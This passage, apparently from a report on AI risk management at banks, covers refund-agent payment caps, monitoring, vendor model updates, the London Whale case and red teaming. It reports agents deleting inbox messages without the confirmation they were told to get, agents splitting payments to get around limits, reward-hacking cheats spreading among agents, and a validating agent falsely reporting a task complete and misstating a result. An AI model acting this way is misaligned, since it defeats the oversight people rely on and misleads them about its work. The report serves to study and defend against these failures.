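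If an employee spent two minutes approving each of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly decisions, the work would take about 333 hours, or a little over two full-time jobs. Supervision would take less time, but the supervisor needs a realistic chance to act. If the money leaves four seconds after the agent decides, someone watching a list of completed refunds can stop only later refunds, and only if they have a switch they can use without a manager's permission.

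Approval can also become a formality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did this because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session.

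The Singapore Consensus also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. Some of these users may therefore be replacing approval with supervision instead of abandoning oversight.

Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, and a model reviewed the actions for another. People in the third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

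The standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than case-by-case approval did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. A bank that wants a firm limit on its refund agent should set the rule to "never", because "ask" leaves the decision to a person who may approve out of habit.

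Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent. On 10,000 refund requests a month, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

### What a cap on payments guarantees

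A cap on payments works even if nobody is watching the agent or can predict its behaviour. Suppose the agent's use statement limits refunds to $100 each and $25,000 a day, and the bank's payment software refuses any refund that would break either limit. The agent can then refund at most $25,000 a day, whatever customers type and whichever version of the model the vendor has installed. The limit holds even if the agent behaved better in tests than it does with customers.

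If the bank takes n days to notice a fault and stop the agent, then

loss from wrong refunds ≤ n × $25,000.

A fault could cost up to $50,000 if it lasts two days and up to $750,000 if it lasts 30. An agent that approved every request would pay out about $13,000 a day without reaching the daily cap. Lowering the cap to $15,000 would reduce the maximum loss over 30 days to $450,000, but would also delay more legitimate refunds on busy days.

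The cap has to be in the payment software, because a model might not follow an instruction to stay below $100. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox. The software also has to keep a correct total when several copies of the agent run at once. If ten copies each read a daily total of $24,900 and then pay $100, the total reaches $25,900. The software can prevent this by reserving the money before it approves each payment.

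An agent may find a way around a limit without breaking it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The study also notes that agents look for another route when denied permission. A refund agent that can't pay $180 might pay $90 twice, so the bank also needs a limit per customer. The use statement sends a customer's third request in a year to staff, which limits each customer to $200 a year, so a thief would need 125 accounts to take $25,000.

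*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For instance, an agent might be allowed to change a customer's email address and to email statements. Either action could be harmless, but together they could send the customer's statement to a stranger. The refund agent can't do this if its tools allow only the actions in its use statement.

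A limit on money does not bound every harm the refund agent could cause.

| Harm | Example | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | The agent wrongly refuses 500 customers $40 each | Have staff review refusals |
| Disclosure | It tells a customer about somebody else's account | Give it access only to the logged-in customer's account |
| False promise | It tells a customer that the bank will waive next year's fees | Use fixed wording for decisions |
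| Discrimination | It refuses people with poor English more often | Test matched requests, since no simple limit prevents this |

The $25,000 daily cap can cause harm. If a computer fault wrongly charges 3,000 customers $40 each, the agent can refund only 625 of them on the first day. The other 2,375 have to wait unless staff step in.

### When agents copy one another

Agents that behave well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, and told agents to report any problem they could not complete.

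Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see a shared record that listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent cheated. A bank that approved 20 such agents one at a time would expect one or two to cheat, but it could expect about 19 to cheat once they had all seen an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and found that 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted into the record than afterwards.

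All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results don't predict how often refund agents would cheat, but they show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

Suppose the bank divides the refund work among 20 copies of its agent, which can read one another's closed cases. One copy finds that labelling a doubtful fee "bank error" gets the refund approved, and the others follow. Every refund is below $100, but if each copy has its own daily cap of $25,000, together they can pay out $500,000 in a day. The bank should therefore set one cap for all of them. It could also stop the copies from reading one another's decisions. If they need to share cases, the validator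 should plant a bad case in the shared record and test all 20 together. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can remove much of a system's value to a bank, as with the staff assistant's narrow use statement. Agents with narrow jobs lose less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many organisations evidently find agents useful under such limits, and the refund agent loses little value if it can't pay more than $100.

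Restricting use would sacrifice more of the staff assistant's value. Suppose the bank replaces its empty text box with 50 tested templates, which cover 80 percent of requests. Employees could no longer make the other 400,000 requests a month. At five minutes saved per request, that is a loss of about 33,000 hours, or the work of some 220 people. The filter's 19,400 false alarms waste only about 1,600 hours. The templates would also keep employees from discovering new uses such as the loan-agreement check.

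Some employees would use public chatbots on their own phones instead. If they sent one in ten of those 400,000 requests this way, 40,000 requests a month would bypass the bank's access rights, filters and logs, and some might contain customer data. The bank's records would still show almost no untested use. The bank can block public chatbots on its own computers, but it can't easily stop someone from photographing a screen. It's hard to establish how often bank staff use public chatbots against the rules, since they have a reason not to report it. But the users who turned off hundreds of approval prompts show how people may react when a control slows them down.

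The bank can reduce this temptation by building the three levels of permission into the software, with an open box for low-stakes work and templates for the tested tasks. Validators could test a form on perhaps 300 past cases, and the 40 loan officers could then use it to get the debt limit, the borrower's figure and the page numbers for both. If the form is quicker than typing a request, most of them will probably use it. Other teams also need a fast way to get a form approved. If approval takes three months, many will keep using the open box or their phones.

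## Monitoring use and performance after approval

After a bank gives its loan officers a tested form for checking debt limits, it still has to find out whether they use it and what other staff type into the assistant's free-text box. Banks are used to monitoring scorecards, but they lack most of what they need to monitor a staff assistant.

### What a scorecard's monitors compare

The scorecard's monitors compare this quarter's applicants with those in the development sample, and loan losses with the card's predictions. Each comparison can miss a problem that the other catches. In the earlier example, a rise in low-scoring applicants pushed the stability index over its threshold. If borrowers in each score band still repay as they used to, the card still works and the bank declines more people. In a recession, the index may stay near zero because the applicants look the same as before, even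 though twice as many of them default.

The index means nothing without a reference population, and the bank can't calculate a bad rate until it learns which loans went bad.

| Monitoring task | What the scorecard has | What the staff assistant has |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability | Applicants in the development sample | At best, requests from a pilot |
| Error against outcomes | Loans that defaulted within 24 months | For most requests, no recorded outcome |
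| Thresholds | The bad rate at which a score band loses money | No common cost of an error |
| Periodic review | One use to compare with the approved statement | Hundreds of uses, some of them unreported |

A bank can use a pilot as a rough reference population for the assistant, but it has no similar source of data on outcomes. For example, when an employee pastes a translated paragraph into an email, nobody records whether the translation was right.

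### A monitoring procedure for the staff assistant

The bank first needs a log of each request, its attachments, the answer, the user's department and the model version. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest recording all interactions or a sample of them. A sample is enough to measure common tasks, but a 1 percent sample would have only an 18 percent chance of including any of the month's 20 loan-agreement checks. The bank should therefore log every request. Employees will have pasted customer data into some requests, so the log needs the same protection as the customer files.

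Software can then group the requests by task, using the kind of clustering that validators use to build test sets. If the bank clusters all 2 million requests into 10,000 groups, the average group has 200 requests, and the 20 loan checks will probably end up in a larger group about company accounts. Clustering each department's requests separately works better. A lending department with 600 employees would send about 30,000 requests a month, and 20 requests with a loan agreement attached are much easier to find among those.

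The bank should next compare the current mix of tasks with the approved one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list "query domain stability" among the indicators a bank may need. The scorecard's stability index would show a large shift, such as translation growing from 5 to 15 percent of requests. But the index handles new tasks badly, because their old share is zero and the formula divides by it. If the bank replaces the zero with a tiny share, such as one in a million, the loan checks add only 0.00002 to the index, which has a threshold of 0.10. The bank should therefore list new groups separately, however small they are.

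Reviewers then grade a sample of answers, taking more from the high-risk groups. With only 20 loan checks a month, they can grade every one. The bank also records errors and misuse reported by employees or customers, along with the model version involved. These reports alone give a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose the assistant gives 2 million answers a month and reviewers find faults in 1 percent of a random sample. That implies about 20,000 faulty answers a month, so if employees report 200, the bank learns of only about 1 percent of them.

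Finally, someone has to decide whether a new group of requests is a new use. Under the bank's existing rule for what counts as one use, a new group of retirement messages can be counted with the birthday messages, but the loan checks need their own approval. A minimum size, such as ten requests a month, would keep the list manageable. It shouldn't apply to tasks that affect decisions about money, customers or the law, because a single question about a $200 million loan can matter more than 10,000 questions about office parties.

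When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve and OCC advise it to consider analysing the new use and reviewing the controls. The bank can follow this advice when approving the loan checks. To analyse the new use, it might run the assistant on 100 past loans for which it knows the right answer, and might find that the assistant does well on original agreements but overlooks amendments. In reviewing the controls, it would then check whether the document search can reach the amendments folder and whether officers see the page each figure came from.

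The bank also has to decide what the 40 officers may do in the meantime. It can take precautions, as it can when it uses a covered model before validation is complete. For example, it could let the officers keep using the assistant, but only as a second check after they have compared the accounts with the agreement themselves.

### How many requests a reviewer has to read

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that monitoring may cover "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. Random review finds such events slowly because they are rare.

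Suppose employees misuse the assistant in a particular way once in every 10,000 requests, or 200 times a month. The chance that a random review of 1,000 requests includes at least one case is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case of a problem that occurs in 1 in 10,000 requests, the bank needs to review about 30,000 requests a month (solving 0.9999^n = 0.05 for n). At one minute each, the reviews would take 500 hours a month, or more than three full-time employees. If reviewers recognise only half of the cases they read, the bank needs to review about 60,000 requests.

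A bank that keeps reviewing 1,000 requests a month has about an even chance of seeing the misuse within seven months, by which time it will have happened 1,400 times. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes two and a half years.

Targeted sampling can be far more efficient. Suppose a rule selects the 1 percent of requests that come from lending staff and include a loan agreement. If these 20,000 requests contain 160 of the 200 cases of misuse, one in 125 involves misuse. The bank needs to review only about 375 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

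This assumes that whoever wrote the rule knew roughly what the misuse would look like. If the selected requests contained only 2 of the 200 cases, the rate among them would be one in 10,000, and the bank would again need 30,000 reviews. If they contained none, reviewing them would never find the misuse. So the bank should keep part of its sample random. With 600 targeted reviews and 400 random ones, it would almost certainly see the misuse that the rule was designed for, and would have a 98 percent chance of noticing an unexpected task that makes up 1 percent of requests. It would probably miss an unexpected task that is much rarer. The bank must also leave the targeted reviews out of its overall error rate, because it chose those requests for being risky.

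### When the vendor changes the model

The assistant can change without any action by the bank. Many vendors offer an alias, a fixed name that they can point to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine developers they examined also offered names for specific versions, so a bank can avoid the alias. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. Developers can also change the filters, the hidden instructions or the way they route requests without changing the model.

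Unannounced changes appear to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each model assigned to its next piece of text, and detected 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and several companies may host. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers would avoid unannounced changes.

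*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a statistical test that ordinary customers can run cheaply to detect changes in a model. The bank can send the service a few short prompts every day and test whether the responses still follow the old pattern. A daily test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will raise three or four false alarms a year. A real alarm shows that something changed, but not whether complaint summaries got worse. The bank should also check that its contract permits such tests, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

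Vendors announce model retirements in advance, but the notice can be short. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date (*Model deprecations*). Revalidating the platform and its 200 uses by the combined approach takes 530 working days of validator time. To finish within 60 days, or about 42 working days, the bank would need about 13 validators working on it full-time from the day of the announcement.

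*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how open-source applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, handled model retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82 percent of switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. The share was 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, but 13 percent for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. Only 4.5 percent of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Banks presumably handle retirements better than volunteers do, but they could still miss failures like one that Kim describes. After a retirement, an application that identified dog breeds kept running and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a bank's summariser responded to errors by filing a standard sentence, the failure would be just as hard to notice.

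Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service set a deployment to upgrade to each new default version, to upgrade only when its current version expires, or not to upgrade automatically, in which case it stops working when that version is retired. The last option is safer for the refund agent, because staff can handle its requests by hand while validators test the replacement. Microsoft carries out the upgrades it manages region by region, so employees in London and Toronto might use different versions in the same week. An upgrade can also reach a region before customers there can get the new version separately, which would prevent the bank from testing it there first.

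### Upgrades that improve the average

Newer models usually do better overall, but they can still do worse on some questions, which a bank would miss if it approved an upgrade on the average score alone. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 benchmark questions 50 times each, and counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but pass rates reliably fell on 8.3 percent of the questions and rose on 11.3 percent.

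The validator should therefore compare versions one complaint at a time. Suppose the old version mishandles 39 of the bank's 1,000 test complaints and the new one mishandles 30. If the old version summarised 15 of those 30 correctly, and five of those 15 allege fraud, the new version has a serious problem despite its better total. Running every complaint 50 times on the new version would take 50,000 runs, as many as the summariser makes in two and a half months. The bank could instead repeat only 100 important letters, which would take 5,000 runs.

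Validators can't easily predict which letters a model update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether signals available when a model runs can identify answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. No signal worked across all three families of tasks. The bank therefore has to choose which letters to check by how much an error would matter.

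The size of a decline also depends on how strictly the bank marks the answers. Xu and Wu found that scores on the instructions test fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but only 0.04 points when they allowed small differences in format. An employee reading a summary might not notice such differences, but software that expects the disputed amount on the second line might file the wrong figure.

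An AI grader can also change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a grader misjudged 22.6 percent of the cases it had previously judged correctly after its underlying model was upgraded from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. If the bank upgrades the summariser and its grader on the same day, it can't tell whether a rise in flagged summaries comes from worse summaries or the new grader. It should upgrade them separately and check the new grader against human grades before using it.

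Switching vendors is a bigger change than most upgrades. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven developers score the same 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between models was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for the share of specific words such as names and dates, even though the prompt gave explicit counting rules. If the summariser also scored urgency from 1 to 100 and staff handled everything above 80 first, a new vendor's model could move different customers to the front of the queue, and the bank would have to set the threshold again.

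### When the same request gets different answers

A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model may not. Suppose the refund agent approves a certain borderline request 90 percent of the time. Two customers with identical cases would get different decisions 18 percent of the time, and a monitor who looked only at the approval rate would miss the inconsistency.

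*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how often five models gave identical answers when they repeated three financial tasks. The models answered questions from the annual reports of three large banks, wrote client messages in a fixed format, and turned questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times per setting. When temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5 percent of runs. At a slightly higher temperature, one of the small models fell to 56 percent on the annual report questions but stayed at 100 percent on the other two tasks.

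The paper goes too far in recommending small models for regulated work and calling the largest one non-compliant. Both authors work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models, and 16 identical answers are compatible with a true repetition rate as low as 81 percent. Exact repetition is also a strict test, because two differently worded summaries can be equally good. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. A summariser that omitted the same fraud allegation every time would get a perfect score. Their main remedy isn't always available, because the OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested don't accept a temperature setting.

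An agent can reach the same decision each time it runs but take different steps to get there. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents on invented compliance and data problems. In one configuration, three runs reached the same decision on 84 percent of cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. Some of these differences are harmless, such as looking up two facts in a different order. But when given a record with a negative trade price, the agent chose to quarantine it in all three runs and called the tool for alerting a human in only one. The refund agent's log therefore needs to include every tool call, with its inputs and results, as well as the final decision.

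When a bank compares systems, the number of runs matters because it affects how consistent each system appears. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time will give the same answer in all of three runs 73 percent of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43 percent of the time. A vendor could therefore make its agent look more consistent by running fewer repeats.

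Total scores vary much less between runs than single answers do. *QuantEval* (2026) tested three commercial models on financial questions and reasoning, and their scores had a standard deviation below one percentage point over three runs. A bank can therefore track the summariser's average score from one run of its test set, but it needs repeat runs to learn how much the output for a particular customer might vary.

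### Which changes should trigger revalidation

Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to retest the implementation after any change to the model, its data source or the environment it runs in. Retesting everything each time would overwhelm the validators, so the response should depend on what changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose similarly graded responses for developers, who would fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its abilities, update its documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and disclose changes to components such as filters. The table adapts their proposal for a bank.

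| Event | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retires a version | Rerun the fixed tests for every use, and revalidate the top tier |
| The daily check suggests an unannounced change | Ask the vendor, and rerun the tests for the top tier |
| The bank changes its instructions, documents or tools | Retest the uses that depend on them |
| A new group of requests affects important decisions | Assess it as a new use |
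| Errors or incidents cross a threshold | Find the cause, and revalidate that use |
| The bank switches vendors | Validate the platform and its uses again |

Small changes can add up. If each of six updates in a year adds half a percentage point to the error rate, no single update crosses a one-point threshold, but together they add three points. The bank should compare each new version with the one it originally validated as well as with the previous one.

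### Whether monitoring can replace validation before use

If validating a generative tool before launch is nearly impossible, as the June article in American Banker argues, a bank could launch first and rely on monitoring. This has some appeal for the staff assistant, because employees' real requests are better evidence of how it is used than requests a tester invents, and a vendor's update can make an earlier validation out of date within weeks.

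The drawback of monitoring is that its evidence comes from decisions the bank has already made using the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets one loan check in 20 wrong. A test on 100 past loans would reveal about five errors before any officer relied on an answer. At 20 live checks a month, collecting 100 would take five months, and the five wrong answers would concern about $50 million of lending.

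Monitoring also finds only errors that somebody can recognise. If the assistant wrongly reports no breach, its answer looks like a correct one, and the officer has no reason to complain. The bank may discover the error 18 months later, when the borrower defaults, or never, if the borrower recovers. A scorecard's errors also take a long time to appear, but the missed payments show up in the bank's records whether or not anyone suspected the scorecard was wrong. To find the assistant's errors sooner, a reviewer has to compare the accounts with the agreement again. This is the same work as testing on past loans, except that the bank may already have acted on the answer.

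A shadow run avoids much of this exposure. For a few months, the officers check agreements by hand while the assistant does the same checks, and nobody acts on its answers. The bank gets evidence from current loans, but it saves no time until the run ends, and it can only set up a run for a task it knows about.

Monitoring alone is enough for some uses. An employee who asks for a birthday message can see at once if it has the wrong name, and the mistake does no harm. The bank can also rely on monitoring to catch wrongful payments by the refund agent, because the payment cap limits what the bank can lose. But a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up, so the bank should test refusals before launch.

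A validator can't test a task that nobody has thought of yet, so the bank's first evidence about it will come from monitoring. The sooner the bank detects an untested use, the less harm that use can do. If the bank discovers the loan checks after one month, 20 untested answers will have reached its loan officers, compared with 140 after seven months.

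## Arranging effective challenge

A bank may learn from monitoring that 40 loan officers rely on the staff assistant for a task it has not been tested on. Nothing will change unless someone judges whether the assistant's answers are right and has enough authority to restrict the use. Validators call this effective challenge, and banks have struggled with it even for narrow models.

### What the guidance requires of a challenger

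*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's cover letter to that year's guidance, says effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC ask for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. Expertise and standing are close to competence and influence, but independence is not the same as a good incentive. A validator who reports to a different executive from the developers is independent, but still has an incentive to approve models if their bonus depends on clearing 30 a quarter. The 2026 guidance mentions misaligned incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest that a bank should consider when it defines roles.

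The agencies also changed their guidance on who should validate models. In 2011 they generally expected validators to be staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party critically reviewed that work and did further checks. The 2026 guidance drops this description and says the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

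This lets a bank use the person who knows most about a system, even if that person works in the wrong department. However, rigour is hard to check. An examiner can read an organisation chart in a minute, but has to redo part of a review to find out whether it was thorough.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The press called the trader behind the huge positions the London Whale. He and the other traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed as much as $350 billion.

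One of the models involved had a single, fixed use, which was to estimate value-at-risk (VaR) so that the bank could compare it with a limit. VaR here means a one-day loss that the portfolio should exceed on only about 5 trading days in 100. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that quotes the bank's own report at length, describes how a new version of this model was approved.

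A quantitative analyst who worked with the traders built the new model. The analyst had never designed a VaR model before and felt rushed by the head of the trading operation. There was some reason to think the old model overstated the risk. Losses should have exceeded its estimate 12 or 13 times a year, but by the analyst's account they never had in the previous year.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. The chief executive and the chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time staff expected the new model to be ready, instead of ordering the traders to cut their positions. The head of trading told the analyst to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January. On its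 first day in use, the new model put the office's VaR at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model.

The reviewers had noticed that the analyst ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and called this "error prone". They asked for improvements but set no deadlines and did not follow up, and the office never finished the work. They did little back-testing (comparing the model's past estimates with actual losses) because the office lacked the data. According to the bank's report, they did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, although the bank normally ran old and new models side by side for several months. The analyst's documentation had predicted a higher VaR, but the Senate investigators found no evidence that the reviewers asked why it had halved.

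Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the VaR fell partly because of an error in a spreadsheet formula. The bank concluded that the error had probably halved the volatility, the size of the price swings used in the estimate. The model also contained a component that nobody had approved. The bank conceded that pressure may have made the reviewers hurry and left them "more willing to overlook the operational flaws".

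The bank also kept the old limit of $95 million, although staff had recommended a new limit of $70 million. If the new model reported half as much risk for the same positions, the old limit was equivalent to about $47.5 million on the new scale, and the office was still well over that. By the end of March the traders had tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. On 6 April the new model showed a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have shown $192 million. The bank withdrew the new model in May.

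This history partly supports the agencies' 2026 statement about structure. The Model Review Group belonged to the bank's risk division, not to the office whose model it reviewed. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, the bank also had the office's senior risk officer report to the bank's chief risk officer instead of to the head of the office. When investigators asked whether this had made a practical difference, the officer answered, "Not really." An article in American Banker makes the same point about older scandals. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither was designed to challenge anyone.

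But organizational structure also contributed to the failure. The analyst who built the model reported to the trading side and then ran it every day, so nobody outside the business was likely to spot the errors. A separate reporting line is cheap and easy to verify, so a bank should keep it, but should still judge its reviewers by the changes their reviews lead to.

Supervisors did no better at the time. The bank sent the OCC copies of its emails about the new model, and the OCC asked no questions. After the losses, the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", a ground on which supervisors can still act under the 2026 guidance. JPMorgan Chase entered consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve in January 2013, about a year after the model's approval.

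### Who can challenge a general-purpose system

JPMorgan's reviewers had a model with a fixed use, daily profits and losses to check it against, and an older model to compare it with. The staff assistant's validators have none of these, and no single validator can assess a legal summary, a credit calculation and a computer program equally well.

The usual remedy is a panel of specialists from the business lines. The validator designs the test and draws the sample, and the specialists mark the answers. If the bank examines ten important uses a month, with 100 cases each, and two specialists each spend ten minutes on every case, the marking takes about 333 hours a month, or a little over two full-time jobs. Spread over 20 specialists, that is about two days each. A large bank can spare this time, though the specialists' managers may resent it.

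The specialists often have a stake in the result. Loan officers are the best judges of the loan-agreement checks, but the 40 who rely on the assistant want to keep it. The bank could pick credit officers who have never used it for this task, and the validator could mark some of the cases again. A panel also covers only the subjects the bank thought of when it chose the members. If an employee starts asking the assistant about Japanese inheritance tax, the validator should record the use as untested instead of asking a lawyer who doesn't specialize in it to review the answers.

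It is hard for a validator to be both independent of a foundation model and knowledgeable about it. A scorecard's validator can be both, because the developers' files are inside the bank. The people who know most about a foundation model work for the vendor and want to sell it, and the vendor's documents leave out much of what they know. Almost everyone inside the bank is a user. The validators are probably among the 40,000 employees with access to the assistant, and one of them might ask it to draft the report on its own validation, which the bank should at least forbid.

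A validator's influence depends on what they can realistically stop. No executive will switch off the whole assistant because of 20 loan checks, so a validator can do more with smaller powers that the bank grants in advance, such as withdrawing one form, blocking uploads of loan agreements, or limiting what one department can do.

JPMorgan's unfinished improvements suggest that validators could also have the power to make approvals expire. For example, a validator might approve the loan officers' form on condition that the developers connect the document search to the folder of amendments by 30 June. If they miss the date, the software turns the form off. The developers then have to ask for more time, whereas at JPMorgan somebody would have had to notice that the work was late and demand that the bank stop using the model.

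The validator has little influence over the vendor, since one bank is unlikely to persuade a large developer to retrain its model. But the bank can rewrite its own instructions to the model, stay on an older version until the vendor retires it, or move a use to another vendor's model.

### Adversarial testers and outside auditors

An adversarial testing team, or red team, tries to make a system fail. For the refund agent, the testers might pose as customers, invent hardship stories, or hide instructions in an uploaded letter. The bank can reward them for each failure they confirm, which gives them a better incentive to find failures than a validator has when there is a queue to clear. Their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because real customers don't behave like testers.

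With two teams, the bank can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose the first finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it finds half of everything, its 15 are half of a total of

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The teams found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about 5 remain. This estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If both teams take their ideas from the same AI model, they will tend to find the same weaknesses. With an overlap of 14, they would have found only 21 different weaknesses, and the formula would give a total of about 21. The bank would then wrongly conclude that almost nothing remained.

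Outside auditors have no stake in the launch, but the bank chooses them, pays them and tells them what to examine. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan used outside law firms to help prepare its reports. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) quotes a sceptic who said this did not reduce the bias as long as the bank's employees directed the work. The sceptic also said the review should have established how the risk models meant to protect the bank "got dismantled".

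The 2011 cover letter called for a clearly written scope of work for outside help, but it also matters who writes the scope. If the staff assistant's project team asks an auditor to test drafting and document search, the auditor can do so thoroughly without looking at a loan agreement. The validators or internal audit should write the scope and receive the report directly.

### AI systems as validators

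AI agents could do some of the validation. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes a trial of this at Discover, a US credit card company, using public data. One group of agents built models and another validated them. A person gave each agent its task and could correct it.

The validating agents compared the builders' documentation with a modelling guide, rebuilt the model, examined which inputs mattered most and tested the model on altered data. A judge agent then reviewed their work. The building and validating agents ran on the same older language models. The paper calls the validators' judge "a replica" of the builders' judge, with a background in model risk management added. The modelling guide was AI-generated for illustration.

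The table shows precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly fraud or default, before and after the validating agents shifted the input data.

| Data | Precision on normal data | Precision on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (284,807 transactions) | 97.6% | 54.1% |
| Card approval | Close to 100% | 99.8% |
| Credit risk (32,581 loans) | 97.2% | 52.2% |

On the fraud data, accuracy fell only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent because nearly all the transactions were legitimate, so a validator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. On the credit data, accuracy fell from 93.4 to 79.1 percent, close to the 78 percent or so that a model would have scored by giving every loan the more common label.

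The card approval result should have made a validator suspicious. Near-perfect scores often mean the inputs contain the answer. The data preparation had included totals of each applicant's good and bad debts, and a model with access to those totals would have little left to predict. Okpala and colleagues instead took the stable scores as a sign that the model had captured the patterns well.

The published log of the credit risk validation shows how the agents went wrong. One agent altered the test data but reported the task complete without running the model on that data. The human supervisor noticed that the results were missing. On the second attempt, the software calculated an AUC (a measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.766 for the shifted data, but the agent reported 0.823. The judge's published summary contains no objection. It also credits the agents with identifying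 the top ten inputs, although the log lists nine. The researchers had checked the outputs by hand and judged them accurate.

Today's models are much stronger and would probably avoid most of these slips. But a stronger checker can still share the remaining errors of the system it checks. Suppose the staff assistant gets 5 percent of loan checks wrong, and so does an AI checker. The only possible answers are "breach" and "no breach", so when both are wrong they agree, and nobody looks again. If p is each one's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

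chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between errors | Disagreements per 1,000 checks | Errors that pass per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 26 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

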